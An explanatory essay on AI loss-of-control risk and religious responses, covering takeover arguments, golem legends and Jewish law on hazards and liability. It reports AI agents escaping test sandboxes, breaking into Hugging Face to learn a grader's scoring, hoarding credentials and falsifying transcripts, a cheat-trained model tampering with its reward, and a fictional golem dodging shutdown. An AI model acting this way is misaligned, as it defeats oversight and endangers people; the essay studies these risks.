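# Religious responses to the prospect of machines overtaking human control

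## What does it mean for machines to overtake human control?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought. Current systems write, plan and program, and as "agents" they carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of their builders fear that humanity could lose the power to direct them, and religious authorities and thinkers have begun to respond to that fear. Rabbis have revisited the golem of Jewish legend, a human-shaped being that people make from earth and bring to life with holy names. The Vatican published a doctrinal note on AI in 2025, and in 2026 Pope Leo XIV wrote his first encyclical, a teaching letter to the whole Catholic Church, on the subject. Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist and Protestant writers have written essays, letters and appeals.

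Religious responses to AI have a potential audience of most of the world. In *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, the Future of Life Institute estimates that about 84 per cent of people belong to a traditional religion, and complains that their views hardly figure in strategic discussions of AI. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the technology, has helped bring about several of the religious statements.

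### Three forms of lost control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems that matter to them. Specialists disagree about how severe the failure must be for the term to apply. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses it whenever human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and unintended, possibly catastrophic consequences follow. By that standard, a failure lasting only a week could count. Others reserve the term for cases in which there is no clear way to regain control. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found both usages in the literature and proposed a three-step scale: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

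In a **takeover**, AI systems gain power against the will of the people who should direct them. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a takeover without robots or armies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by whoever infected them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith among the writers of older scenarios in which AI systems rapidly seize control of the world.

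In a **gradual handover**, people delegate decisions to machines step by step until they can no longer take them back. Employment is the usual example. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a possible path in which AI becomes good enough for wide use, employers replace workers with it, and people end up with neither paid work nor the means to buy what they need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), treat this as an existential risk, a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. They argue that people could lose their influence over the main systems of society without any single breakthrough in AI or any openly hostile machine. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, also forecasts a gradual loss of control, but there is little evidence for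 that forecast.

**Concentrated control** is a different complaint, in which a few people or companies use AI that obeys them to rule many others. A government that watched every citizen with AI surveillance and enforced its orders with autonomous weapons would no longer depend on soldiers and police officers who might refuse. Amodei has warned of abuse both by authoritarian states and within democracies, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his call for new civil-liberties laws and great caution with surveillance and autonomous weapons.

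The remedies for machine takeover and for concentrated human control can conflict. Someone who fears takeover may want only a few people to control the strongest systems, under tight security, which someone who fears concentrated control wants to prevent. An AI that follows its owner's orders perfectly removes the danger of takeover, but it would also be ideal for a tyrant to use.

### The events of 2026

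In February 2026 the fear of takeover still rested mainly on argument. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report* that month, a review of the evidence prepared with help from over 100 experts, and judged that existing systems could not yet cause loss of control, as Computer Weekly reported. In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. The agents escaped their isolated test computers, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 that joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident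 and the road ahead* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discusses three cases in which its own models entered real computer systems without permission. Both companies suspended part of their training for some weeks that summer, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model reached the internet through a configuration error, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In his essay, also published in September, Amodei asked every leading company to admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

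Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and gave the company the right to remove non-public information. They found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would mark their test. Even so, one of the investigators called the breach a major warning shot, and perhaps the last that people will get, in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence.

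Ordinary carelessness was partly to blame. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what was happening. Anthropic blames its own incidents on poor operational security and faults in the models. Both probably played a part at OpenAI too.

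### The secular case for takeover

The argument is older than the systems it concerns. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, break into other machines and collect resources, because a system with any goal at all has reasons to do these things. Bostrom, a philosopher, gave the argument book length in *Superintelligence* (2014); his title refers to an AI system that exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. The case comes down to five premises:

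1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability.
2. Greater ability does not bring good aims.
3. Most aims make it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Competition discourages caution among the builders.
5. Testing may miss the fault.

A capable AI system with bad aims and a reason to seek power would be dangerous, and its makers might release it anyway because of competition and weak tests. It follows only that a takeover could happen, and people who accept every premise can still disagree widely about how likely that is.

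Nobody knows how far AI's abilities will grow (premise 1). Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI began to help with AI research. Amodei believes that the speed-up began in the summer of 2026. That November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was overtaking human abilities "in domain after domain". His company sells such systems, and critics have accused it of hype. But a weaker premise may also be enough for the argument. Machines might overtake human control without even reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to match humans across most intellectual tasks. When the July agents pooled their work, they reached results that Wijk and colleagues judged a single agent of similar skill probably could not have reached.

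Premise 2 has a philosophical and a practical version. Bostrom makes the philosophical claim that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Anyone who believes that reason itself leads a mind towards the good will reject this. The practical version starts from how developers train AI. They reward behaviour that scores well rather than writing aims into a system, and the system learns whatever scores well. OpenAI cites an old example, a program for a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. In a more alarming experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which it could cheat. In simulations, that model escaped the environment meant to contain it, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy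 a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor the public models that Anthropic tested alongside it misbehaved to the same degree. So aims depend heavily on training, which is some comfort, but it also means that engineers have to supply good aims and can fail to do so.

The July breach fits half of premise 3 well. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access, information and credentials, because these would be broadly useful to the group. Omohundro's chess robot does much the same. The evidence for the other half, about avoiding shutdown, is weaker. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own task, and some that crashed or ended their own runs, so that the others could learn something. An advocate of the argument can reply that the shared goal persisted, which is what the theory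 is really about, but seeing a will to survive in this evidence is still a stretch.

Amodei writes of a commercial "race to the bottom", and his own company, Anthropic, is an example. Anthropic admits that by the spring of 2026 it was producing new training exercises faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month and flagged over 10 per cent of the exercises as faulty. Rivalry between states may be harder to restrain. Alberto notes in a newsletter essay, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's plan, while President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold China back. Companies did pause in 2026 despite this competition, but only for weeks and after something had gone wrong. Amodei still considers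 a general halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

Bengio and colleagues warned in February that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic later conceded that its pre-release audits had given no sign of faults as severe as those behind its own incidents. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning showed an intention to fool the automated scorer and never a human reader, but the transcript could still mislead an investigator who relied on it. This premise has perhaps the firmest evidence of the five, because the companies testify to it against their own interest.

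### What religious speakers mean, and with what authority

The dangers of gradual handover and concentrated control do not depend on this whole argument, because a society can hand its decisions to perfectly obedient machines, and a tyrant would prefer obedient ones. Religious speakers who warn that machines may rule us often mean one of these two dangers, whereas an AI researcher would mean takeover.

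Two Christian scholars illustrate the difference in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar*. Noreen Herzfeld, who holds degrees in both computer science and theology, described a gradual handover, fearing that AI would speed up war until humans dropped out of the decisions and no one was accountable for them. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, was worried about concentrated control, and said that people had silently let large corporations shape their future. Herzfeld also discussed alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, or aims that are good, and asked whose values the machine would follow. Many AI researchers are stuck on an earlier question, whether anyone can make it reliably follow any values at all. Even if Herzfeld and Delio are right about everything they said, their remarks lend little support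 to the five premises.

Who is speaking matters just as much. The Catholic Church has the clearest ranking of documents, with encyclicals, which are letters from the pope, near the top. Catholics owe an encyclical's teaching sincere assent, even though popes hardly ever use these letters to define doctrine infallibly. Its moral principles have more authority than its description of a technical situation, for which a pope depends on advisers. A doctrinal note, which a Vatican department issues with the pope's approval, explains existing teaching and applies it to a new question. Doctrinal notes rank below encyclicals, as a pope's speeches and messages generally do.

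Judaism, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism each lack a single authority on doctrine. Jews bring practical questions to rabbis, who decide them by halakhah, the religious law that grew out of the Bible, the Talmud (a record of ancient rabbinic debate), and later codes and rulings. A rabbi's written answer, argued from precedent, is called a responsum. It guides the person who asked and the communities that accept that rabbi's authority, and it gains force if later rabbis cite it. Another rabbi may rule the opposite way.

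A fatwa has a similar place in Islam. It is an opinion on a question, given by a mufti, a scholar trained in Islamic law. Unlike a judge, a mufti cannot enforce his opinion, and a Sunni Muslim who doubts it may ask someone else. Many Shia Muslims follow one senior jurist and treat his rulings as binding on themselves. Councils of jurists also issue collective opinions, which have wider influence than a single scholar's, but no council speaks for all Muslims.

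Hindus and Buddhists look to teachers, monasteries and lineages for guidance. The Dalai Lama has great influence among Tibetan Buddhists but no authority over a monk in Sri Lanka or a Zen priest in Japan. No text on AI can therefore count as the Hindu or the Buddhist position.

A joint statement commits the people who agree to it, more politically than doctrinally, and contains only what all of them could accept. In November 2024, for example, leaders from the Christian Council of Nigeria and Jama'atu Nasril Islam, a Muslim umbrella body, met in Abuja and issued a communiqué on the direction of AI in their country. Organisers can also influence the content of such statements. The Future of Life Institute co-organised the Abuja meeting and provided support and expertise for a consultation of African bishops in Nairobi the following July.

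An individual essay has no authority beyond its argument and its author's reputation. The institute has published a series of such essays by guest writers. "A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities", for example, presents one Hindu view, and other Hindus are free to disagree with all of it.

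## What do the golem stories say about losing control?

Jews told stories of artificial people for more than a thousand years before the first known written account of one that grew dangerous. Writers on AI usually have in mind the golem of popular culture, a clay servant that turns on its master. Vudka (2020), in *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence*, calls the golem one of the earliest prototypes of AI and says that in most of the stories it becomes independent and wreaks havoc. That description fits the plays and films of the twentieth century but not the older texts.

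### A silent man and a pious one

The oldest golem story is in the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b). Rava, a fourth-century rabbi, teaches that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He cites a verse of Isaiah about sins that separate people from God, and infers that a person without sin would share God's power to create. Rava then makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that a colleague made him, and tells him to return to his dust. The Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025) prints the passage with its sequel, in which two other rabbis study the Book of Creation (*Sefer Yetzirah*) every Sabbath eve, produce a calf and eat it. The book is a treatise on how God made the world from letters and numbers.

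Nothing escapes anyone's control in this story. It doesn't use the word "golem", which occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, for something unformed. Zeira gives no reason for his order, and *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, in The New Atlantis, notes that he does not openly condemn Rava for making the man. Later readers concentrated on the man's silence. An essay in the Jewish journal Sapir compares the scene to a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Some authorities made speech the limit of what people could create. The prayer book of Rabbi Naftali Zvi Herz (1560), quoted in English by Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, teaches that people can form a creature using the Book of Creation but that only God can make it speak.

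In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries the Hasidei Ashkenaz, a circle of Jewish pietists in Germany, developed a ritual for making such a creature and were the first to use "golem" as its regular name. Gershom Scholem, the leading historian of Jewish mysticism, describes the ritual in an encyclopaedia article now online as Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*. The mystics shaped a figure from untouched earth and walked round it while reciting combinations of letters and the name of God. To undo the work, they walked the other way and recited the letters in reverse. The golem did no work for its makers. Scholem thought the ritual served only to bring on ecstasy, and Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* quotes his remark that the golem was dissolved as soon as it was made. Moshe Idel, who wrote the most comprehensive study of the golem, adds that similar creatures appear in Arabic magic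 before the German pietists. He also stresses the ritual's role as a religious test, arguing in a passage that Vudka quotes that a mystic who could make a speaking man would have come close to God's own creation of Adam.

The golem story of Ben Sira and the prophet Jeremiah contains a warning. In the version that Sefaria's *Golems, Gender, and Magic* dates to the end of the thirteenth century, Ben Sira wants to study the Book of Creation, but a voice tells him that he cannot do it alone, so he goes to his father, Jeremiah. After three years of study, a man stands before them with the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", on his forehead. The man can speak, and he begs them never to repeat the experiment. They erase the first letter, the aleph, which leaves *met*, "dead", and the man turns to ashes.

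In a longer version, the words on the forehead are "God is truth", and the creature himself scrapes away the aleph with a knife. When Jeremiah asks why, he answers with a parable. Two men persuade an architect to teach them his craft, then set up on their own, charge less, and take his customers. In the same way, the creature explains, people who see that Jeremiah and Ben Sira can make a man will say there is no God except these two. He then tells them how to unmake him by reversing the letters.

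Scholem connects the Ben Sira legends with idolatry, giving a made thing the worship, trust or authority that belongs to God. The parable extends this idea to the makers, whom people would worship. The golem himself is harmless. He understands theology better than the prophet who made him, and he asks to be destroyed.

### The golem that grew

The golem itself first becomes dangerous in stories about Elijah of Chelm, a Polish rabbi who died in 1583 and had a reputation for working wonders with the names of God. In the earliest known account, though, the golem works for Elijah without trouble until he removes the holy name and it turns to dust. That account dates from about 1630 to 1650, and Wikipedia gives it in English.

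Loss of control enters the golem stories in a letter by Christoph Arnold, a German Christian scholar, which Johann Christoph Wagenseil printed in a Latin work on the Talmud in 1674. On the Main Line (2011), a blog on Jewish history, summarises the letter. Arnold describes the golem as a servant for housework that keeps growing larger and stronger, so its owner has to erase the aleph on its forehead before the golem gets too big. Polish Jews told him, or told his informants, that Elijah had waited too long and could no longer reach the forehead, so he ordered the golem to bend down and take off his boots. When he erased the aleph, the heavy body fell and crushed him.

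Elijah's descendants told the story differently. Rabbi Jacob Emden, writing in 1748, had heard it from his father. In his account, as translated in Wikipedia's *Golem*, Elijah saw the golem growing and feared that it would destroy the universe. The golem scarred his face as he pulled the holy name from its forehead, and then it fell to dust. The family may have preferred a version in which their ancestor survived. Both accounts are hearsay written down about a century or more after Elijah's death, so they are good evidence only of what people were saying by then. Scholem found no legend of a dangerously growing golem earlier than the ones about Elijah.

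Arnold's golem never disobeys. It bends down when Elijah tells it to, and he dies because he has let it outgrow his reach. In Emden's version, the golem at least injures Elijah as he unmakes it, though Emden does not say that it meant to. In both versions, Elijah loses control for a while because he can no longer safely stop something that matters to him. Neither golem attempts a takeover or has any plans or desires, and each is a threat only because of its size.

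### The legend moves to Prague

The most famous golem story is also the newest. Its golem is made by Judah Loew, the rabbi of Prague who died in 1609 and whom Jews call the Maharal. Leiman, in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, found no Hebrew book from the sixteenth, seventeenth or eighteenth century that credits Loew with a golem. Some of these omissions are significant. Yedidiah Tiah Weil, a Talmud scholar born in Prague, listed several golems in a sermon of 1780, including Elijah's, but did not mention Loew's. In 1784 Saul Berlin recounted how Loew had used a divine name to bring Prague Castle down from heaven, but his example of a golem was one made by another rabbi.

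Leiman concludes that the golem became linked to Loew between 1780 and 1835; the first printed versions he knows of are from 1836 and 1837. Scholem thought that storytellers transferred the legend from Elijah to Loew in the second half of the eighteenth century, so the two datings overlap only between 1780 and 1800. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, nobody knows why the storytellers picked Loew.

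The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* tells the best-known Prague episode. Loew animates the golem by putting the name of God in its mouth, and puts it to rest before every Sabbath. One Friday he forgets. The golem suddenly grows, flies into a rage and rampages until Loew runs out of the synagogue and tears the name from its mouth. Loew causes the disaster by forgetting a routine task, and he can still stop it within minutes.

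Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, made the legend famous with a 1909 book. He presented it as an old manuscript by Loew's son-in-law, but he had written it himself. In his stories the golem protects the Jews of Prague from the blood libel, the false charge that Jews murdered Christians for their blood. Scholem calls the golem's connection to the blood libel a modern literary invention. Rosenberg's golem is a useful servant that kills nobody, as Leiman points out in correcting a rabbinic journal that had supposed otherwise. But it takes orders literally. When Loew's wife tells it to carry water and nobody tells it to stop, it floods the house. Chayim Bloch reworked the book in German, and translations spread it through Europe, America and the Middle East. The modern image of a violent golem comes more from Paul Wegener's 1920 silent film and H. Leivick's 1921 Yiddish play.

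The legend contains three warnings, from different periods. The medieval warning is against idolatry, and its remedy is not to make such creatures, even harmless ones. The seventeenth-century warning is against growth, and its remedy is to act while the golem's forehead is still within reach. The twentieth-century warning is against literal obedience, and its remedy is to give better orders. Someone who heeded only one warning could still run into the other two dangers. For example, Elijah's command about the boots was clear and the golem carried it out, so better orders would not have helped him.

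### Wiener's wishes and Scholem's computer

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, developed the point about literal obedience in his short 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* He takes his argument from other tales, and the golem has only a tiny part. He mentions, as if it were history, that Loew claimed to have breathed life into clay, and at the very end he calls the machine the modern counterpart of the Prague golem.

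Norbert Wiener relies mainly on two stories. In Goethe's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water, forgets the words that stop it and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a couple receive a talisman that grants wishes and ask for £200. A company representative then tells them that their son has died in an accident at his factory and offers them £200. Wiener concludes that magic grants what people ask for, even if they meant or should have asked for something else. He expected learning machines to behave in the same way. A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory as its program defines it, even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the definition includes that side's survival.

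Wiener argued that feedback keeps people from ruining themselves in this way all the time. We usually approach a goal in steps, compare each result with what we wanted, and turn back if something is wrong. If a machine works by itself and cannot be inspected until it has finished, people cannot correct it along the way, so its designers have to foresee everything. Wiener wrote that he would not like to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree. Fail-safe devices did not reassure him much, because engineers can build them only against dangers they have already recognised. He wanted people to stay involved, with an expert correcting machine translations and a doctor completing machine diagnoses.

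Arbesman reads the passage on the monkey's paw as an early discussion of alignment, and that seems right. OpenAI's boat-racing program is a small, harmless case of what Wiener described. But unlike Omohundro's chess robot, Wiener's machine does not gather resources or resist being switched off, so his argument about wishes supports only part of the modern case that machines might take over. He comes closest to the rest of that case when he discusses the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, where the Devil plays a game against God, who created him. Wiener argues that the contest is real only if God is less than omnipotent and might lose, and he sees the inventor of a game-playing machine as a limited creator in the same position.

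He also anticipated that people would hand over control gradually. Some people, whom he called gadget worshippers, admire machines because they obey without talking back. He suspected that they also wanted to escape blame for terrible decisions, such as an official's decision to start a nuclear war, by leaving them to a device that seems objective.

Scholem made his own, more lighthearted comparison a year later. The Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, had built a new computer, and he suggested that its designer, Chaim Pekeris, call it Golem Aleph. Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come and explain the name, which he did on 17 June 1965. According to the National Library of Israel, his speech compared the two creations. Loew's golem drew its life from the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet, whereas the computer needed only zero and one, a simplification that Scholem thought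 the old mystics would have welcomed. The golem was powered by the name of God and the computer by electricity. Scholem also noted that the golem grew, while computers could be expected to shrink.

Scholem doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its own mistakes, but the new machine seemed able, in some ways, to learn and improve itself, a difference that has become more important since. He congratulated the builders on this advance over the old mystics. He jokingly complained that the institute had never funded his proposed department of demonology and magic, and then told the computer and its maker, "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world." Scholem was entertaining guests at a dedication and knew how little history there was behind the legend, so it would be a mistake to treat his words as a forecast.

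### Does the analogy hold?

A golem has one maker, or a few who work together, and they are supposed to be holy. Rava's teaching reserves such power for the righteous, and Ben Sira needs three years of study with a prophet. Rival companies build AI, hiring for skill and competing for speed. Jeremiah can end the danger he was warned about by no longer making golems, but if one AI company stops, the others can carry on.

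A golem can also be stopped by erasing a letter from its forehead, and everyone in the stories knows where that letter is. An AI model is a file that can run in many copies at once, so shutting down one copy would have stopped only one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. While all the copies run on the company's own computers, the company can still cut them off together. If they spread to hijacked machines elsewhere, as Amodei fears, there may be no complete list of them.

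The golem's abilities are also a poor match for those of current AI systems. It is usually mute, and it grows bigger without getting cleverer. AI systems talk fluently, so Rabbi Zeira's test would not expose them, and people worry about them mainly because of their skill. The traditional ending may also encourage false confidence. The critic in The New Atlantis notes that the golem, unlike Frankenstein's monster, is always tamed, and that modern readers take this to mean that technology need not escape our control. Whether people could tame a runaway AI is still disputed, and the legend is not evidence either way.

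Defenders of the comparison can answer the point about the off switch with the Chelm story. Elijah had one too, but he could not reach it, and in Arnold's version using it killed him. In *Out of Reach*, a retelling on LessWrong, a forum where many writers on AI safety publish, the rabbi's trick fails because the golem understands what he is after. When he asks it to pick up a book, it stretches out an arm and keeps its head high. When he asks it to take off his boots, it kneels with its back to him. This twist is modern fiction and has no standing as Jewish tradition, but it turns the old story into one about a machine that avoids shutdown. Even without the twist, Elijah's delay has a parallel in OpenAI's slowness to act on the early signs of trouble in 2026.

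The essay in Sapir argues that golem makers have lost control before they begin, because a golem can only be made with the name of God, which nobody controls. This is an elegant reading of Elijah's golem, but it implies that every maker loses control, and Rava and the German pietists used the same holy letters without losing control of anything. To apply to AI, the argument also needs a reason to think that computing power resembles the divine name. The essay offers only a comparison with putting too powerful a circuit board into an old computer.

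Others apply the legend to the makers' character. Aish's *AI and the Golem* (2025) draws the lesson that raw power without truth collapses into dust, and Beyond Berlin's *When AI builds itself, Prague's Golem awakens* asks whether people are wise enough to deserve the power to create. Rabbi Byron Sherwin made the fullest case of this kind in *Golems Among Us* (2004), which The New Atlantis reviews at length. He counts both corporations and machines as golems, because people create them with words and can end up ruled by them. He argues that God expects people to continue the work of creation, and that a golem-maker's wisdom is above all knowing when to stop.

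The reviewer objects that Sherwin uses the word "golem" so broadly that it is hard to tell whether he draws his conclusions from the legend or reads them into it. The reviewer also objects that some of Sherwin's signs for when to stop, such as creatures running amok or becoming our masters, would appear only after control had been lost. The second objection does not apply to the story of Ben Sira. He and Jeremiah unmake their golem as soon as they succeed in making it, before it has hurt anyone, because it has told them what would follow if people learned of it.

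## How does Jewish law treat a dangerous creation?

The classical codes of halakhah don't cover machines that act by themselves, so a rabbi who gets a question about AI has to argue from the nearest case in their rules about roofs, dogs, oxen, fires and slaves. Two works do this at length. Daniel Nevins's *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019) is a responsum for the Conservative movement, which treats halakhah as binding but adapts it more readily than Orthodox Judaism does. Yitzhak Grossman's *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology* (2024) surveys mostly Orthodox opinion. Grossman is a scholar who has served as a judge on rabbinical courts.

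Both authors mainly ask what kind of being a machine is and who is responsible for what it does. Neither discusses the laws on household hazards or possible danger to life, which bear more directly on whether anyone may build a machine that might escape control. Those laws can be extended to AI by analogy, but neither author gives a ruling that supports doing so.

### May one keep a hazard?

Deuteronomy 22:8 commands anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof, so that nobody falls off and the builder does not bring bloodshed on the house. Roofs were flat, and people used them. The builder has this duty from the start, before anyone has fallen. Maimonides, who codified all of Jewish law in the twelfth century, requires the parapet to be at least ten handbreadths high and strong enough to lean on. He extends the duty to wells and pits in a courtyard, and to anything else that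 could kill someone, which its owner must remove or make safe. He also does not let people claim that the risks they take are nobody else's business.

The rabbis of the Talmud even considered whether fate excuses the owner of a roof without a railing (Shabbat 32a). The school of Rabbi Ishmael noticed that the Hebrew verse calls the victim "the faller" before he has fallen, as if his fall had been certain since creation. The owner is still guilty, because God brings about misfortune through guilty people.

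Rabbi Nathan inferred from the same verse that no one may raise a vicious dog or keep a rickety ladder at home (Bava Kamma 15b). If an owner refuses to get rid of the danger, the court puts him under a ban until he does. Rabbinical courts in Babylonia could not collect certain fines, but they could use the ban to force people to remove a hazard.

A roof with a parapet is lawful and useful, but an owner must get rid of Nathan's dog and ladder. An AI system is more like the roof than the dog only if someone can build a barrier that contains it. In July 2026, OpenAI tested its agents on computers it thought it had isolated, and the agents got out. By Maimonides's standard, a parapet that gives way when someone leans on it does not count. The company could answer that an owner may repair a parapet and go on using the roof.

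The Mishnah, the collection of rabbinic law on which the Talmud comments, records a dispute about an ox known to gore (Bava Kamma 4:9). Its owner ties it up and locks it in properly, but it gets out and gores again. Rabbi Meir makes the owner pay, while Rabbi Judah exempts him because he did guard it. Rabbi Eliezer holds that the only way to guard such an ox is with a knife, and a later rabbi, Abaye, traced this opinion to Nathan's rule about the dog and the ladder. Maimonides sided with Judah. A halakhic argument for destroying an AI system after one escape could therefore cite Eliezer, but the law of the ox as Maimonides codified it would not be enough to support it.

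### How much risk does the law allow?

Under the Mishnah (Yoma 8:6-7), rescuers dig through a collapsed building on the Sabbath even if they do not know whether anyone is inside or still alive. Rabbis usually settle doubts by asking what is true in most cases, but Samuel, a third-century authority, taught that they must not do so when a life is at stake (Yoma 84b). He cited Leviticus 18:5, which tells people to live by God's commandments, and argued that this means they should not die by them. Only the bans on murder, idolatry and certain sexual relations outweigh the duty to save a life.

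The Talmud also forbids drinking water that has stood uncovered, because a snake may have left venom in it. The rabbis conclude that danger calls for more strictness than ritual prohibitions do (Hullin 10a). In the sixteenth century, Moses Isserles, the leading codifier for the Jews of central and eastern Europe, made this a general instruction to worry more about a doubtful danger than about a doubtful prohibition.

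But the rabbis also tolerated some risks because everyone took them. They believed bloodletting was dangerous at hours ruled by Mars, and Friday had such an hour. People let blood on Fridays anyway, and the rabbis allowed it, quoting Psalm 116, "God protects the simple" (Shabbat 129b). Moshe Feinstein, the most influential Orthodox authority in America, relied on the same verse in the 1960s when he declined to forbid smoking. Eliezer Waldenberg, a rabbi in Jerusalem, later forbade it because of the medical evidence.

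These rules conflict, and later rabbis tried to say where each applies. Jacob Ettlinger, a nineteenth-century German rabbi, wanted to explain why Jews may cross the sea if even a remote risk to life counts. He distinguished a danger that is already present, as in the collapsed building, from one that may arise later. In the second case, a traveller may rely on the fact that most ships arrive. Ezekiel Landau, the chief rabbi of eighteenth-century Prague, had drawn a similar line when someone in London asked him about an autopsy that might help doctors treat future patients. He refused because no such patient was at hand. Otherwise, he argued, Jews could grind medicines every Sabbath in case somebody fell ill.

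How Jewish law treats a runaway AI therefore depends largely on whether the danger is present or future. In February 2026, when the case for takeover rested mostly on argument, the danger looked like a future one, as in Ettlinger's sea voyage. The July breach makes that view harder to maintain, although it put no lives in danger. The voyage is also a poor comparison because passengers choose to risk their own lives, whereas most of the people an escaped AI would endanger have no say in whether anyone builds it. An owner must build a parapet to protect visitors, even though most of them would not fall.

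A possible risk to life can also count in favour of AI. If the technology might cure diseases, stopping it might also lead to deaths, so either side could quote Yoma. Landau's limit weakens both arguments, because neither the future patients nor the future victims are at hand.

Grossman reports that Yuval Cherlow, an Israeli rabbi who specialises in ethics, puts the burden of proof on those who warn of harm. Cherlow reasons that because human beings are created in the image of God, they may research freely unless someone can point unambiguously to the harm. He also believes that nobody will ever create an intelligence equal to a human one, which makes his permission easier to give. Someone who expects AGI within years has reason to ask for a different standard of proof, since by the time the harm is unambiguous it may be too late to prevent.

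### Who pays for the harm?

Nevins and Grossman apply the old rules on payment to machines. If an ox with no record gores another animal, its owner pays half the damage. Once it has gored three times and he has had formal warning, he pays all of it. But the Mishnah also lists animals that count as forewarned from the start, including the wolf, the lion and the snake (Bava Kamma 1:4). One rabbi makes an exception for tame ones, though never for the snake. Nevins asks whether AI belongs with the harmless or the dangerous animals but doesn't answer. The question is hard because an ox's status depends on its own record, and developers keep replacing their models with new ones that have no record yet.

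Jewish law treats the half payment as a fine, and a person who confesses does not owe it. Nevins infers that the owner of a self-driving car who reports an accident himself might owe nothing. That would encourage companies to disclose accidents promptly, but victims would lose the payment.

Fire is a better model for a machine that spreads. Whoever lights a fire pays for what it burns, and the Mishnah also covers fires with several contributors (Bava Kamma 6:4). If one person brings the fire and another adds the wood, the second one pays. If a third fans the flames, he pays, and if the wind does it, nobody pays. Liability falls on the person who completed the danger, if there is one. For AI, that could be whoever lowered the safeguards or connected the system to the internet, even if someone else designed it. Nevins uses only the part about wind, under which an owner is not fully liable if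 a freak gust carries a fire he lit safely.

The same passage contains a case much like delegation to a machine. A man sends fire with a deaf-mute, a mentally ill person or a child, whom the ancient rabbis took to lack legal understanding. No human court can make him pay, though he is answerable to God. If he sends it with a competent adult, the adult pays. In the Talmud (Bava Kamma 59b), Resh Lakish exempts the sender only if he handed over a glowing coal and the messenger fanned it into a flame. If he handed over an open flame, he must pay, because the damage was certain. Rabbi Johanan exempts him even then, unless he also supplied the wood and kindling.

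Yet a man who gives his ox to the same kind of keeper must pay for the damage it does. The rabbis explain that a tied ox tends to work itself loose, while a coal left alone goes out (Bava Kamma 9b). An AI that can copy itself to other computers is surely closer to the ox. Nevins quotes the rule about fire in a note without applying it to AI, but he does draw on a parallel rule about sheep from an early commentary on Exodus. Under that rule, an owner must pay if he sent his sheep to graze on someone else's land with a keeper who lacks understanding.

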